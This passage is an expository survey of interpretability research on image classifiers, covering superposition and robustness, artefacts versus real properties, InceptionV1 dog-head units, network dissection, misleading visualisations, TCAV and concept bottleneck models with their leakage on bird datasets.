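Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. They count a layer's features by how evenly its activity is spread over the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If pᵢ is the share of feature i, the effective number of features is

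F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the amount of superposition is F divided by the number of units. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 97 per cent of the activity and the other three have 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.2. In a layer with two units, superposition would be 2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

In networks that had to tell only two categories apart, adversarial training raised this number, sometimes doubling it. With ten categories, it could lower the number by as much as 60 per cent. If superposition were what makes networks vulnerable, the number should always fall. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the count in the late layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues infer that networks become robust by adding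 features when they have spare capacity and by dropping some when they don't.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to separate 1,000 categories, which leaves less spare capacity than separating ten. They also used a different measure of superposition, and both measures depend on how well an autoencoder recovers a network's features. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether superposition causes vulnerability, but their findings show that a more robust network need not have less superposition. Some attacks could still work through interference if vulnerability depends on which features overlap, and not just how many. There is a hint of this in Gorton and Lewis's small networks, where adversarial training often increased robustness more than the drop in superposition would explain.

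### Grue, artefacts and real properties

Even if a faint pattern predicts fur in new photographs, it might not be a property of fur. Buckner approaches the question through Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People expect emeralds to be green after t, but someone who reasoned the same way with "grue" would expect them to be blue.

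A person who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. They could then object that "green" is artificial because its definition mentions a time, just as English speakers object to "grue". Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in their practices, perhaps through an accident of history.

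W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped human perception so that certain similarities stand out, because responding to them helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. Buckner observes that this gives people a reason to trust familiar predicates, but no reason to think that unfamiliar ones will fail. Quine also expected mature sciences to discard the inborn sense of similarity piece by piece. The patterns in the relabelling experiment do not stand out to people, so Quine's argument gives no reason to trust them. However, networks that learned from these patterns went on to recognise new photographs, a test that grue has not passed.

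A pattern can predict what is in a picture without being a property of the thing pictured. Researchers who debate adversarial examples often ask whether a pattern is signal or noise. Buckner adds a third category, artefacts, which come from the way an instrument or method processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, reveals where the light source is, though nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. During a stay in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras only when he cycled through one particular forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura predicted the forest perfectly but was not a feature of it. Similarly, a network's filters might produce a characteristic ripple whenever they process fine parallel hairs, and that ripple would be an excellent sign of fur without being part of any animal.

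A pattern is not necessarily an artefact just because people cannot perceive it. Plumage that looks dull to people can show strong contrasts to a bird with four types of colour receptor, and those contrasts may be needed to explain why a mating display succeeds. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares are usually a nuisance, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* film.

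The first of Buckner's three proposals for telling artefacts from real properties is to classify non-robust features and trace what produces each kind. For example, pictures generated by early networks often had a faint checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced it to the spacing at which the network applied its filters, and could then suppress it. Buckner would also treat Goh's two constructions differently. Scientists might keep features that pool many weak patterns, which he compares to textures that people cannot recognise. He describes these features as robust, but in Goh's construction they are not. Scientists could drop features that mix robust and non-robust parts, because the robust part predicts the same things better.

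Another way to check whether a pattern is an artefact is triangulation, which Buckner takes from sociology. If very different methods find the same pattern in the same data, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Researchers have to know which design choices produce which features, or they may vary the wrong choices. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is a modest start. But if all the networks learned from the same photographs, a pattern introduced by the cameras would pass this test too.

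Buckner's last proposal is to test whether a pattern is real by intervening. Medicine might have stopped his migraine auras without changing anything in the forest. His main scientific example is protein folding, where networks may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole molecule. If biologists could produce a chosen fold by manipulating such a pattern, he would take this as strong evidence that the pattern is real. He allows that this standard may be too strict for some sciences, which might accept a pattern that is stable across many situations. For fur, a researcher could photograph one animal with several cameras, then wet or clip its coat and photograph it again. If a faint pattern changed with the hairs but stayed the same from camera to camera, it would belong to the coat.

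## Network units that seem to detect fur, eyes and dog heads

Networks can learn from patterns too faint for anyone to see, but researchers also find units in image classifiers that respond to things people have words for. The best-known case is a dog-head unit that *Zoom In* describes in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which include about a hundred kinds of dog. If the description is right, the unit comes close to meeting Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, co-activation and functional role.

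### How units combine into a dog head

Units in earlier layers respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Their activations feed two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, activity in one pathway suppresses the other, which sharpens the difference between them. After three layers, the pathways meet in units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

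The weights also depend on position. Some units respond to a head with a neck only if the head is on the correct side. Training could have produced something cruder, such as a unit that adds up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they are, much as a BagNet does, and so responds to a jumble of these parts as well as to a head. The researchers were surprised that training produced separate pathways, although they also found more direct connections from the parts to the later units.

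According to the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed, a catalogue of InceptionV1's early layers lists fur detectors in the fifth layer and traces the connections that form them.

The evidence for the dog-head unit comes partly from unit visualisation, in which a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Räz notes that the resulting pictures can be as meaningless as adversarial examples, which are produced by similar calculations, unless researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. The picture for the dog-head unit shows an impossible anatomy, but the program produced its contents by raising the activation, so it is evidence of what causes the unit to activate, not just what correlates with it. The researchers also collect the photographs that activate the unit most, which can reveal a second, unrelated trigger, and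 examine the weights to see which earlier units contribute.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah explains why photographs alone are not enough to establish what a unit detects. One InceptionV1 unit responds to photographs of dogs' heads, but it might be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. A visualisation of the unit showed a snout, eyes and fur in a definite arrangement, so Olah concluded that it detects something more like a whole head. He also reports that after his team removed the unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is evidence that the unit helps the network classify those animals, though his slides give no error rates.

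The researchers tested simpler units more thoroughly. For units that respond to curves, they rotated the pictures and watched the activity pass from one unit to the next. They also wrote weights by hand that largely reproduced the units' behaviour. Such tests take much more work for units that respond to dog heads. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

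### Units that respond to unrelated things

Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Zoom In* reports that the unit's visualisations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the unit isn't tracking a subtle property that cats and cars share.

Some of these mixtures seem to come from superposition. One layer has a unit for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Such a unit responds to cats or dogs but also to cars, so its activation alone doesn't show which animal or vehicle is in the picture. The network may still have a clean feature for dogs as a direction across many units, and sparse autoencoders search for such directions.

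Freiesleben doubts that researchers can be sure such a unit has any meaning. Visualisations vary with the random starting picture and the constraints, and people who expect to find human concepts in them tend to find them. His example is three pictures for a single unit, in which a viewer might see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

### Measuring the overlap with human labels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the viewer's judgement with a measurement. They assembled pictures with labels for over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

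For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the pictures, and counted it as active above that level. They then enlarged the map of active positions to the size of the picture and compared it with the pixels people had marked for each concept:

overlap score = pixels both active and marked / pixels active, marked or both

The sums run over all the pictures in the collection together. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the name of the highest-scoring one.

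Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels and people have marked 5,000 pixels as fur. If the two sets share 385 pixels, the score is 385 / (5,000 + 5,000 − 385), or just over 0.04. The unit counts as a fur detector, although more than 92 per cent of its active pixels show something else and it misses more than 92 per cent of the fur.

| Invented case | Marked as fur | Active | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
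| Unit unrelated to fur | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 0.0025 |
| Unit that barely passes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 385 | 0.04 |
| Unit active only on fur, where fur is common | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| Perfect match | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

The threshold is low, but a low score can reflect either poor specificity or poor sensitivity, so it would help to report the two separately. If fur covers 5 per cent of all pixels, a unit that is active only on fur cannot score above 0.10, because the method limits its activity to 0.5 per cent of pixels. Even the unit that barely passes overlaps with fur about 15 times as much as chance would predict, though it might be responding to shaggy surfaces in general.

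Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by noting that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That justifies using the threshold to compare networks, but not to label an individual unit.

They also checked the names by showing raters the 15 picture patches that activated a unit most and asking whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered units for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent respectively. The automatic names in the last layer are therefore fairly good descriptions of what most activates those units, but the raters did not see patches that activated the units less strongly.

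Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random directions that together carried exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so concepts that people can name line up with individual units much more often than with arbitrary directions. With suitably adjusted weights, the network could still give the same answers as before, which shows that a network can be equally accurate with far fewer detectors.

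### Low scores, many units and small losses

Freiesleben finds these results less impressive than they sound. By his account, even the best examples score only 0.30, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in the ResNet, and as many as 37 of its units match "airplane". If each concept had its own unit, one would expect higher scores and fewer duplicates.

López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, interprets the duplicate units more favourably. Each unit covers a slightly different set of pictures, so a typical aeroplane activates nearly all the units and a doubtful one activates only some. Human categories have fuzzy borders too. But the analogy supports a shared concept only if the pictures that activate only some of the units are the ones people find doubtful, and the overlap score doesn't measure whether they are.

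Freiesleben also objects that the units probably play only a small functional role. He cites a follow-up study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing units hardly affected overall accuracy and reduced accuracy for particular categories by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably make the ResNet only slightly worse at recognising aeroplanes. This doesn't follow if the units duplicate one another, because removing all of them could then do far more damage than removing one.

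López-Rubio points to stronger effects in networks that generate pictures. Switching off the units for an object can remove it and leave a plausible background, while switching them on can insert it. Insertion also depends on the surroundings, and researchers often failed to make a door appear in the sky. A classifier might use similar units differently.

Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that discourages units from responding selectively to one category. This could even improve accuracy. The result shows that a network can do without selective units, but a network that has them may still rely on them.

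Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, criticize the ways researchers measure selectivity. In one common method, researchers look at the 60 photographs that activate a unit most and call the unit an object detector if more than three-quarters of them show the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 photographs, so the top 60 are only about one in 12,000 and show little about how the unit responds to the rest.

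Another measure compares μ_A, the unit's mean activation for category A, with its mean for everything else, μ_other:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for one in ten Persian cats and one in 300 other pictures, and zero for the rest. The means are 0.3 and 0.01, and the selectivity is 0.94. But if there are 700 Persian cats and 720,000 other pictures, the unit responds to only 70 of the cats and to 2,400 of the other pictures. Gale and colleagues prefer a measure called informedness, which adds the share of cats the unit detects to the share of other pictures it correctly ignores, and subtracts 1. The informedness of this unit is only about 0.10.

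Gale and colleagues found that the most selective units in AlexNet missed many members of their category, responded to many other things, or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had called object detectors. This is good evidence against units that stand for whole objects. It is weaker evidence against fur detectors, because a perfect fur detector would respond to cats, dogs and bears and so would be a poor detector of any one of them.

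### Several names for the same region

A high overlap score would not settle what a unit represents. Räz compares network dissection to choosing the best explanation from a "bad lot", a phrase from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. The method always picks the best name on its list, even if the right one is missing. Bau and colleagues accept that a unit that represents a concept missing from the list will score badly, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) makes the same point.

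Their own examples show the problem. People described one unit as detecting windows, while the program named it after a chequered texture. Another unit responded to both horses and dogs, and a third to both jets and white ellipsoids. The third resembles Räz's example of the aeroplane and the shiny tube. Longer lists of names would help when the right name is missing, but not when two names apply to the same pixels in every picture, as "fur" and "the visible surface of a furry animal's coat" do.

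Räz recommends combining methods and testing them on artificial pictures. A researcher could show a network pictures of a fur-covered teapot and a feathered cat to see which activates a supposed fur unit. *Zoom In* acknowledges that a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. Correlated units are therefore not enough to establish its claim that networks share features, and the article calls its evidence for that claim anecdotal.

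Some units are hard to name at first but turn out to detect features that people can understand, even if they have never used those features themselves. InceptionV1, for example, has units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The researchers had not expected these units, which probably help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

### When a visualisation misleads

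Visualisation is the main reason for calling Olah's unit a head detector rather than a snout detector. However, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations show almost anything.

The researchers started with two output units of InceptionV1, such as one for feathers and one for doughnuts. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the artificial pictures that arise during visualisation, and it was right 99.49 per cent of the time. They used it to build a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is artificial. On photographs, the new unit responds to feathers, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they did this for the whole output layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method gave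 all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

*Zoom In* studied an unaltered network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated pictures for its output units, whose categories are known, and compared the activations these pictures caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The generated pictures scored close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a generated cat resembled those for a photographed cat about as little as the activations for a photographed aeroplane did. The scores rose in the last third.

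The visualisations activate the right output unit, but apparently by a different route through the network than photographs do. They show what can activate a unit, which may not be what usually does. The test covered only output units, so visualisations of a dog-head unit deeper in the network might do better or worse.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit on predicting a unit's activation when a researcher knows only which pictures produce its lowest and highest values. If the activation runs from 0 to 1, predicting 0.5 for every picture is never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method that uses those two pictures can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because another network could have the same two extremes and respond differently to every other picture.

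The proof shows that visualisations can't guarantee a correct account of what a unit detects, though they can still give useful hints. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm those ideas, and advise researchers to combine them with other evidence, including photographs, as *Zoom In* does. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the dog-head circuit, but it does mean that the case for the circuit depends more on the weights and the removal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues also mention several studies, including Gale's, in which people struggled to make sense of the generated pictures.

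### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even a complete record of a network's outputs may not show how it works inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel as input and outputs its colour, so the finished picture is a complete record of the network's outputs. The researchers could also draw each unit's activation at every position as a separate picture.

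The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. A program varied the networks behind the chosen pictures and sometimes added units or connections. A skull could emerge this way without anyone aiming for one. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the resulting network into layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull pixel by pixel, and the two pictures look identical.

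In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose, mouth and overall shape. The trained network's units form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stays mostly intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and usually destroys its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best, but they say these are typical and have published the full set.

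The trained network might have tidy features along directions that combine several units, so Kumar and colleagues looked for such directions with a standard statistical method. They also changed many weights at once in random directions. The difference between the networks remained, and two other pictures from Picbreeder gave similar results.

A single picture is enough to prove that networks with identical outputs can have different parts. The networks produce the same output for every input, so testing their outputs could not reveal that only one of them has separate parts for the eyes and mouth. Changing the weights does reveal this, which supports Freiesleben's demand for evidence of functional role.

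The skull is much weaker evidence about classifiers trained on photographs. The second network was trained to reproduce one fixed picture, and training did not reward it for being able to draw other skulls. A classifier has to recognise animals that were not in its training data, and a reusable feature for fur helps with that. People also chose the Picbreeder pictures, and symmetry and a face-like layout appeared among the skull's ancestors before the skull itself. The Picbreeder network's tidy parts may be due in good part to those choices. In an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the same kind of evolutionary program produced larger networks when it had to copy finished Picbreeder pictures without human guidance. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not claim that gradient descent always leads to disorder.

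The dog-head circuit falls somewhere between the two skull networks. Its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads look like the duplication that Kumar and colleagues criticise, but they are orderly and meet in units that respond to heads facing either way.

Kumar and colleagues use behaviour as evidence about larger systems. In 2025 they asked the image generator in GPT-4o for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it drew one correctly in all three examples they show. When they asked for an ape with an extra thumb, it failed in all three. They infer that the system has no general way of adding a thumb to a hand. It might also have failed because it draws apes' hands poorly, which asking for an ape with ordinary hands would help to test.

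## Models trained on human labels for body parts

People named the units in InceptionV1 once the network was trained, by looking at what activated them. Researchers can also choose the name first. They take pictures that people have labelled "fur" or "black eye", then either look for a matching direction in a trained network or train a new network to predict the label as a step toward its answer. The resulting feature has a human name and largely agrees with people on the labelled pictures, but it may respond to something else those pictures have in common.

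### Finding a direction for a labelled property

A widely used way to search a finished network is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It has five steps:

1. Collect example pictures of the property, such as furry things, and random pictures as counterexamples. In one test, 30 pictures per property were enough.
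2. Run all the pictures through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of possible activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the examples. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector v.
5. For each picture of a class, such as "cat", calculate how the class score changes when the activations move slightly along v.

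If f(x) stands for the layer's activations for picture x, and h turns those activations into the score for "cat", the change in the last step is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each unit. The TCAV score is the share of cat pictures for which S(x) is positive. An ordinary probe only shows that a layer contains information about fur. TCAV also tests whether the later layers respond to that information, which brings it closer to Freiesleben's demand for a functional role.

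Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new counterexamples, and discard a vector if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In the two classifiers they examined, stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and pictures of women for "apron".

The researchers also tested the method on a case where they could check the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written in it that was sometimes wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people instead looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption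 mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

This is good evidence for steps four and five. It is weaker evidence for the first step, because the researchers could separate the two cues when they collected examples. For the caption vector, they kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels, which is harder to do with fur and the animal it grows on.

### A fur probe that reads grass

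Freiesleben objects that a vector stands for whatever its examples share. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the vector for "basketball" may be a vector for "orange" instead. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes came first, presumably because executives wear suits.

The same can happen with fur. Suppose a researcher collects 100 pictures of furry things and 100 others, and grass appears in 90 of the furry pictures and 10 of the rest. A probe that labels a picture "fur" whenever it detects grass is right about 90 furry pictures and 90 others, so it scores 90 per cent. If the layer's information about fur is noisier and would give only 85 per cent, a probe that can use only one of the two scores higher using grass. If the researcher then balances the pictures so that grass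 appears in 50 of each kind, the grass probe's score falls to 50 per cent, while a probe that reads fur would still score 85 per cent.

Repeating the test 500 times does not reveal this mistake, because only the counterexamples change. The furry pictures stay the same and still contain more grass than random pictures do. Choosing the counterexamples deliberately, for instance bare lawns and tortoises on grass, helps more. Kim and colleagues describe a version of TCAV that contrasts one chosen set of examples with another, though they use it to compare related properties such as stripes and dots.

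A vector can also be partly right. Suppose the "cat" score rises by 3 for each unit of a fur feature. It also falls by 1 for each unit of a grass feature, because most cats in the training pictures were indoors.

| Vector (fur, grass) | Change in the "cat" score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Fur only (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Mostly grass (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Grass only (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

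The TCAV score counts only the sign of the change, so a vector that is mostly grass gets the same perfect score as a clean one. The network's score for "sheep" might well rise with grass. If it does, even the grass-only vector would get a TCAV score of 1, and the researcher would wrongly report that the network recognises sheep by their fleece.

### Models that must name the parts first

A probe can only find what a network has already learned, so *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, proposed building the labelled properties into the network. One part of such a model, g, gives a picture x a score for each property. A second part, f, computes the final label from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh's team found these models about as accurate as ordinary networks.

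This design lets a user see that the model found a black eye and a curved beak before it named the species. If the beak is actually straight, the user can correct the curved-beak score and have the model recompute its answer. Freiesleben mentions these models as one way to make networks rely on human concepts, although few image datasets have the labels they need.

Most tests use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Birds have no fur, but the 312 labelled properties include eye colour, beak shape and wing pattern. Researchers often use a reduced list of 112.

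Engineers can train the two parts sequentially or jointly. In sequential training, g first learns to predict the properties, and f then learns to name the species from g's finished scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the program minimises the error on the species plus λ times the error on the properties, where λ sets how much the properties count. Joint training lets the species labels influence the property scores.

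### What happens when the part is hidden

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that saliency maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. They acknowledge that saliency methods may not suit these models, and the result with the 50 people is another reason for caution.

Covering part of the picture is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out the region a property belongs to and measured how far the property's score moved on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the same score moved when they blacked out a region belonging to another property. The score for tail colour, for example, should change when the tail is hidden but not when the beak is hidden. The table compares a standard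 bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, a later design in which f reads a whole list of numbers for each property.

| Pictures and model | Own region hidden | Another region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares, standard model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares, embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Everyday scenes, standard model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, standard model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
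| Birds, embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the artificial pictures, the standard model depended on the right region. Each place in those pictures held a triangle or a square, independently of the other places. If the model had to guess once the shape was gone, the expected average change would be 0.5. On everyday scenes, where the properties were objects such as bowls and spoons, the right region mattered somewhat more than a wrong one. With birds, the right and wrong regions mattered almost equally. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour after the tail was removed.

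The numbers for birds are small partly because the measure averages over all properties, including those the bird lacks. A black bird's score for "red tail" is already near zero, so it cannot fall much. But this affects both columns, so it does not explain why they are nearly equal.

Someone who knows cardinals will say that a cardinal's tail is red even when a branch covers it, and drawing such inferences is part of having a concept. So a model is not necessarily making a mistake when its prediction stays the same after the tail is hidden. But people give priority to the tail when they can see it. The tail was often visible in the original photographs, and the near-equal columns suggest that the model gave it little more weight than any other part of the bird. A picture of a cardinal with its tail painted blue would be a decisive test.

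Raman and colleagues also kept the relevant region fixed and changed the rest of the picture. On the artificial pictures, a program searched for changes outside one shape that would alter the model's answer about that shape. For the seven-layer standard model, the program could completely reverse the answer, even though the model had passed the hiding test and so normally used the right region. The program could change the rest of the picture without limit, so this finding, like the adversarial examples, is about strange pictures.

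In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested only properties that the bird was labelled as having, and blurred the relevant part instead of blacking it out. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the property's score by 0.034 on average, while blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. The model did use the part to predict species, but a user watching the property scores would hardly have noticed.

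### Labels for species, not for pictures

Much of the trouble with CUB comes from its labels. Different people labelled different photographs, and the labels were noisy, so Koh's team took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of a species had the label "black eye", every photograph of that species received it, even those that don't show the eye. A model can therefore get every label right by recognising the species and recalling the labels assigned to it, without detecting the eye at all.

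Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82 per cent of picture–property pairs. They infer that a model that labels only what is visible in each photograph could not score much higher than that on the species labels. The models they tested scored about 95 per cent. The 82 per cent is an approximate ceiling, because each photograph had a single annotator, who sometimes labelled a tail that was not in the picture. Restricting the comparison to labels the annotators were sure of raised the agreement only to about 84 per cent.

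The researchers then examined where the evidence for each property came from. They used a network built like a BagNet, in which every score depends on one square 33 pixels wide, so they could trace each score to the square that produced it. They counted a score as well placed if the distance from the square to the labelled part was within 15 per cent of the length of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

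| Properties of the | Trained on species labels | Trained on picture labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |

When trained on species labels, the network predicted body, wing and tail properties mostly from the head, where species are easiest to tell apart. Labels for individual pictures reduced this reliance on the head, but the network still located only 8 per cent of tail properties and 4 per cent of leg properties well.

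### Parts that go together

Even if every picture were labeled accurately, a network could still learn to predict one body part from another, because the parts of real animals are correlated. If all birds with black heads in a collection also have black tails, no label can teach a network to tell the two properties apart.

Raman and colleagues put a number on this. Suppose a model already knows some properties perfectly, and s of them are clues to a further property, such as tail colour. Each clue is present with probability at least β, and when present it settles the tail colour with probability at least 1 − α. Then some rule predicts tail colour from the clues alone with an error of at most

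α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, so the model could be right about the tail about 92 per cent of the time without any information from it. This figure is rough because the second term assumes that the clues occur independently, and the markings of real birds do not. The formula shows only that such a rule exists, and training might find a different one, though the hiding tests suggest that on birds it often finds a similar rule.

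### Extra information in the scores

Researchers use the term "leakage" when a property score carries information beyond the property itself. This can happen even when the score is always on the right side of 0.5. Suppose two species both have red wings, and a model gives "red wing" a score of 0.7 for one and 0.9 for the other. Both scores count as correct, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart.

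Margeloiu and colleagues studied models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten properties. They trained models that could use only one property at a time, and compared each with a predictor that received the true value of that property. The predictors' average error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the property. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten properties, so their score for a single property must have contained much more information than its name suggests. Models trained sequentially had errors much closer to those of the predictors.

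Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, found the same contrast on birds. A jointly trained model identified the species correctly 89.0 per cent of the time, and a sequentially trained one 77.1 per cent. When he corrupted half the property scores at random, the sequential model almost stopped working, while the joint model was barely affected, evidently because its scores encoded the species redundantly.

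Rounding every score to yes or no helps very little in models trained with species labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained a probe to name the species from a standard model's property scores, and rounding the scores lowered its accuracy only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. Species labels give every picture of a species the same 112 yes-or-no answers, which are enough to identify the species. With labels for individual pictures, rounding lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points for the standard model and 13 for the embedding model.

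The embedding model has another way to identify the species, because f also receives the longer lists of numbers behind the scores. When trained on picture labels, the model named the species correctly 67.5 per cent of the time, while a probe given only its property scores was correct 52.2 per cent of the time. This counts against Raman and colleagues' recommendation to use embedding models because they are harder to mislead from outside the relevant region. These models' scores seem to be stable partly because the models do not depend on them.

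Some extra information may be legitimate, because a photograph shows shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out, and a model restricted to the labels would identify species poorly. When Saralajew and colleagues gave simple classifiers the labels people had assigned to each photograph, the best of them identified the species only 37.5 per cent of the time. The extra accuracy becomes a problem when a user takes it as evidence that the model relies on beaks and wings. The extra information also interferes with corrections. If f has learned to treat the "curved beak" score as a sign of a certain species, a user who changes that score after looking at the beak also gives f unintended evidence about the species.

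### Tying a score to its part

Several remedies target how the wrong information gets in. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes one for leakage. An ordinary bottleneck model only has to make each property predictable from its internal representation. The new design also predicts the representation from the property. If the representation also contained the species, knowing that the wing is red would not be enough to reconstruct the representation.

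More varied data weaken the correlations between parts. Raman and colleagues trained models on different shares of the property combinations in their collections, then compared the models' scores for pictures that shared one property but differed in others. The more combinations a model was trained on, the less its score for the shared property varied. Breeders could supply a few black-headed birds with white tails, but for many properties the missing combinations do not exist, and researchers would have to make them artificially.

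A more drastic measure is to limit how much of the picture each property score can depend on. Saralajew and colleagues measured how accurately a probe could name the species from the scores as they tightened this limit. Accuracy fell from 72 per cent for a network that uses the whole picture to 43 per cent with squares 33 pixels wide and 16 per cent with squares 9 pixels wide. Most of the information about species had therefore come from outside any one small patch. Accuracy on the properties themselves also fell, from 95.8 to 90.4 and then 76.2 per cent, because a tiny square cannot show the shape of a wing.

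In the network with 33-pixel squares, blurring the relevant part did lower a property's score, by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08. But the head accounts for most of this effect. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head properties by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their properties by an average of 0.135. The network used the head to predict the head's properties, and often to predict the tail's as well.

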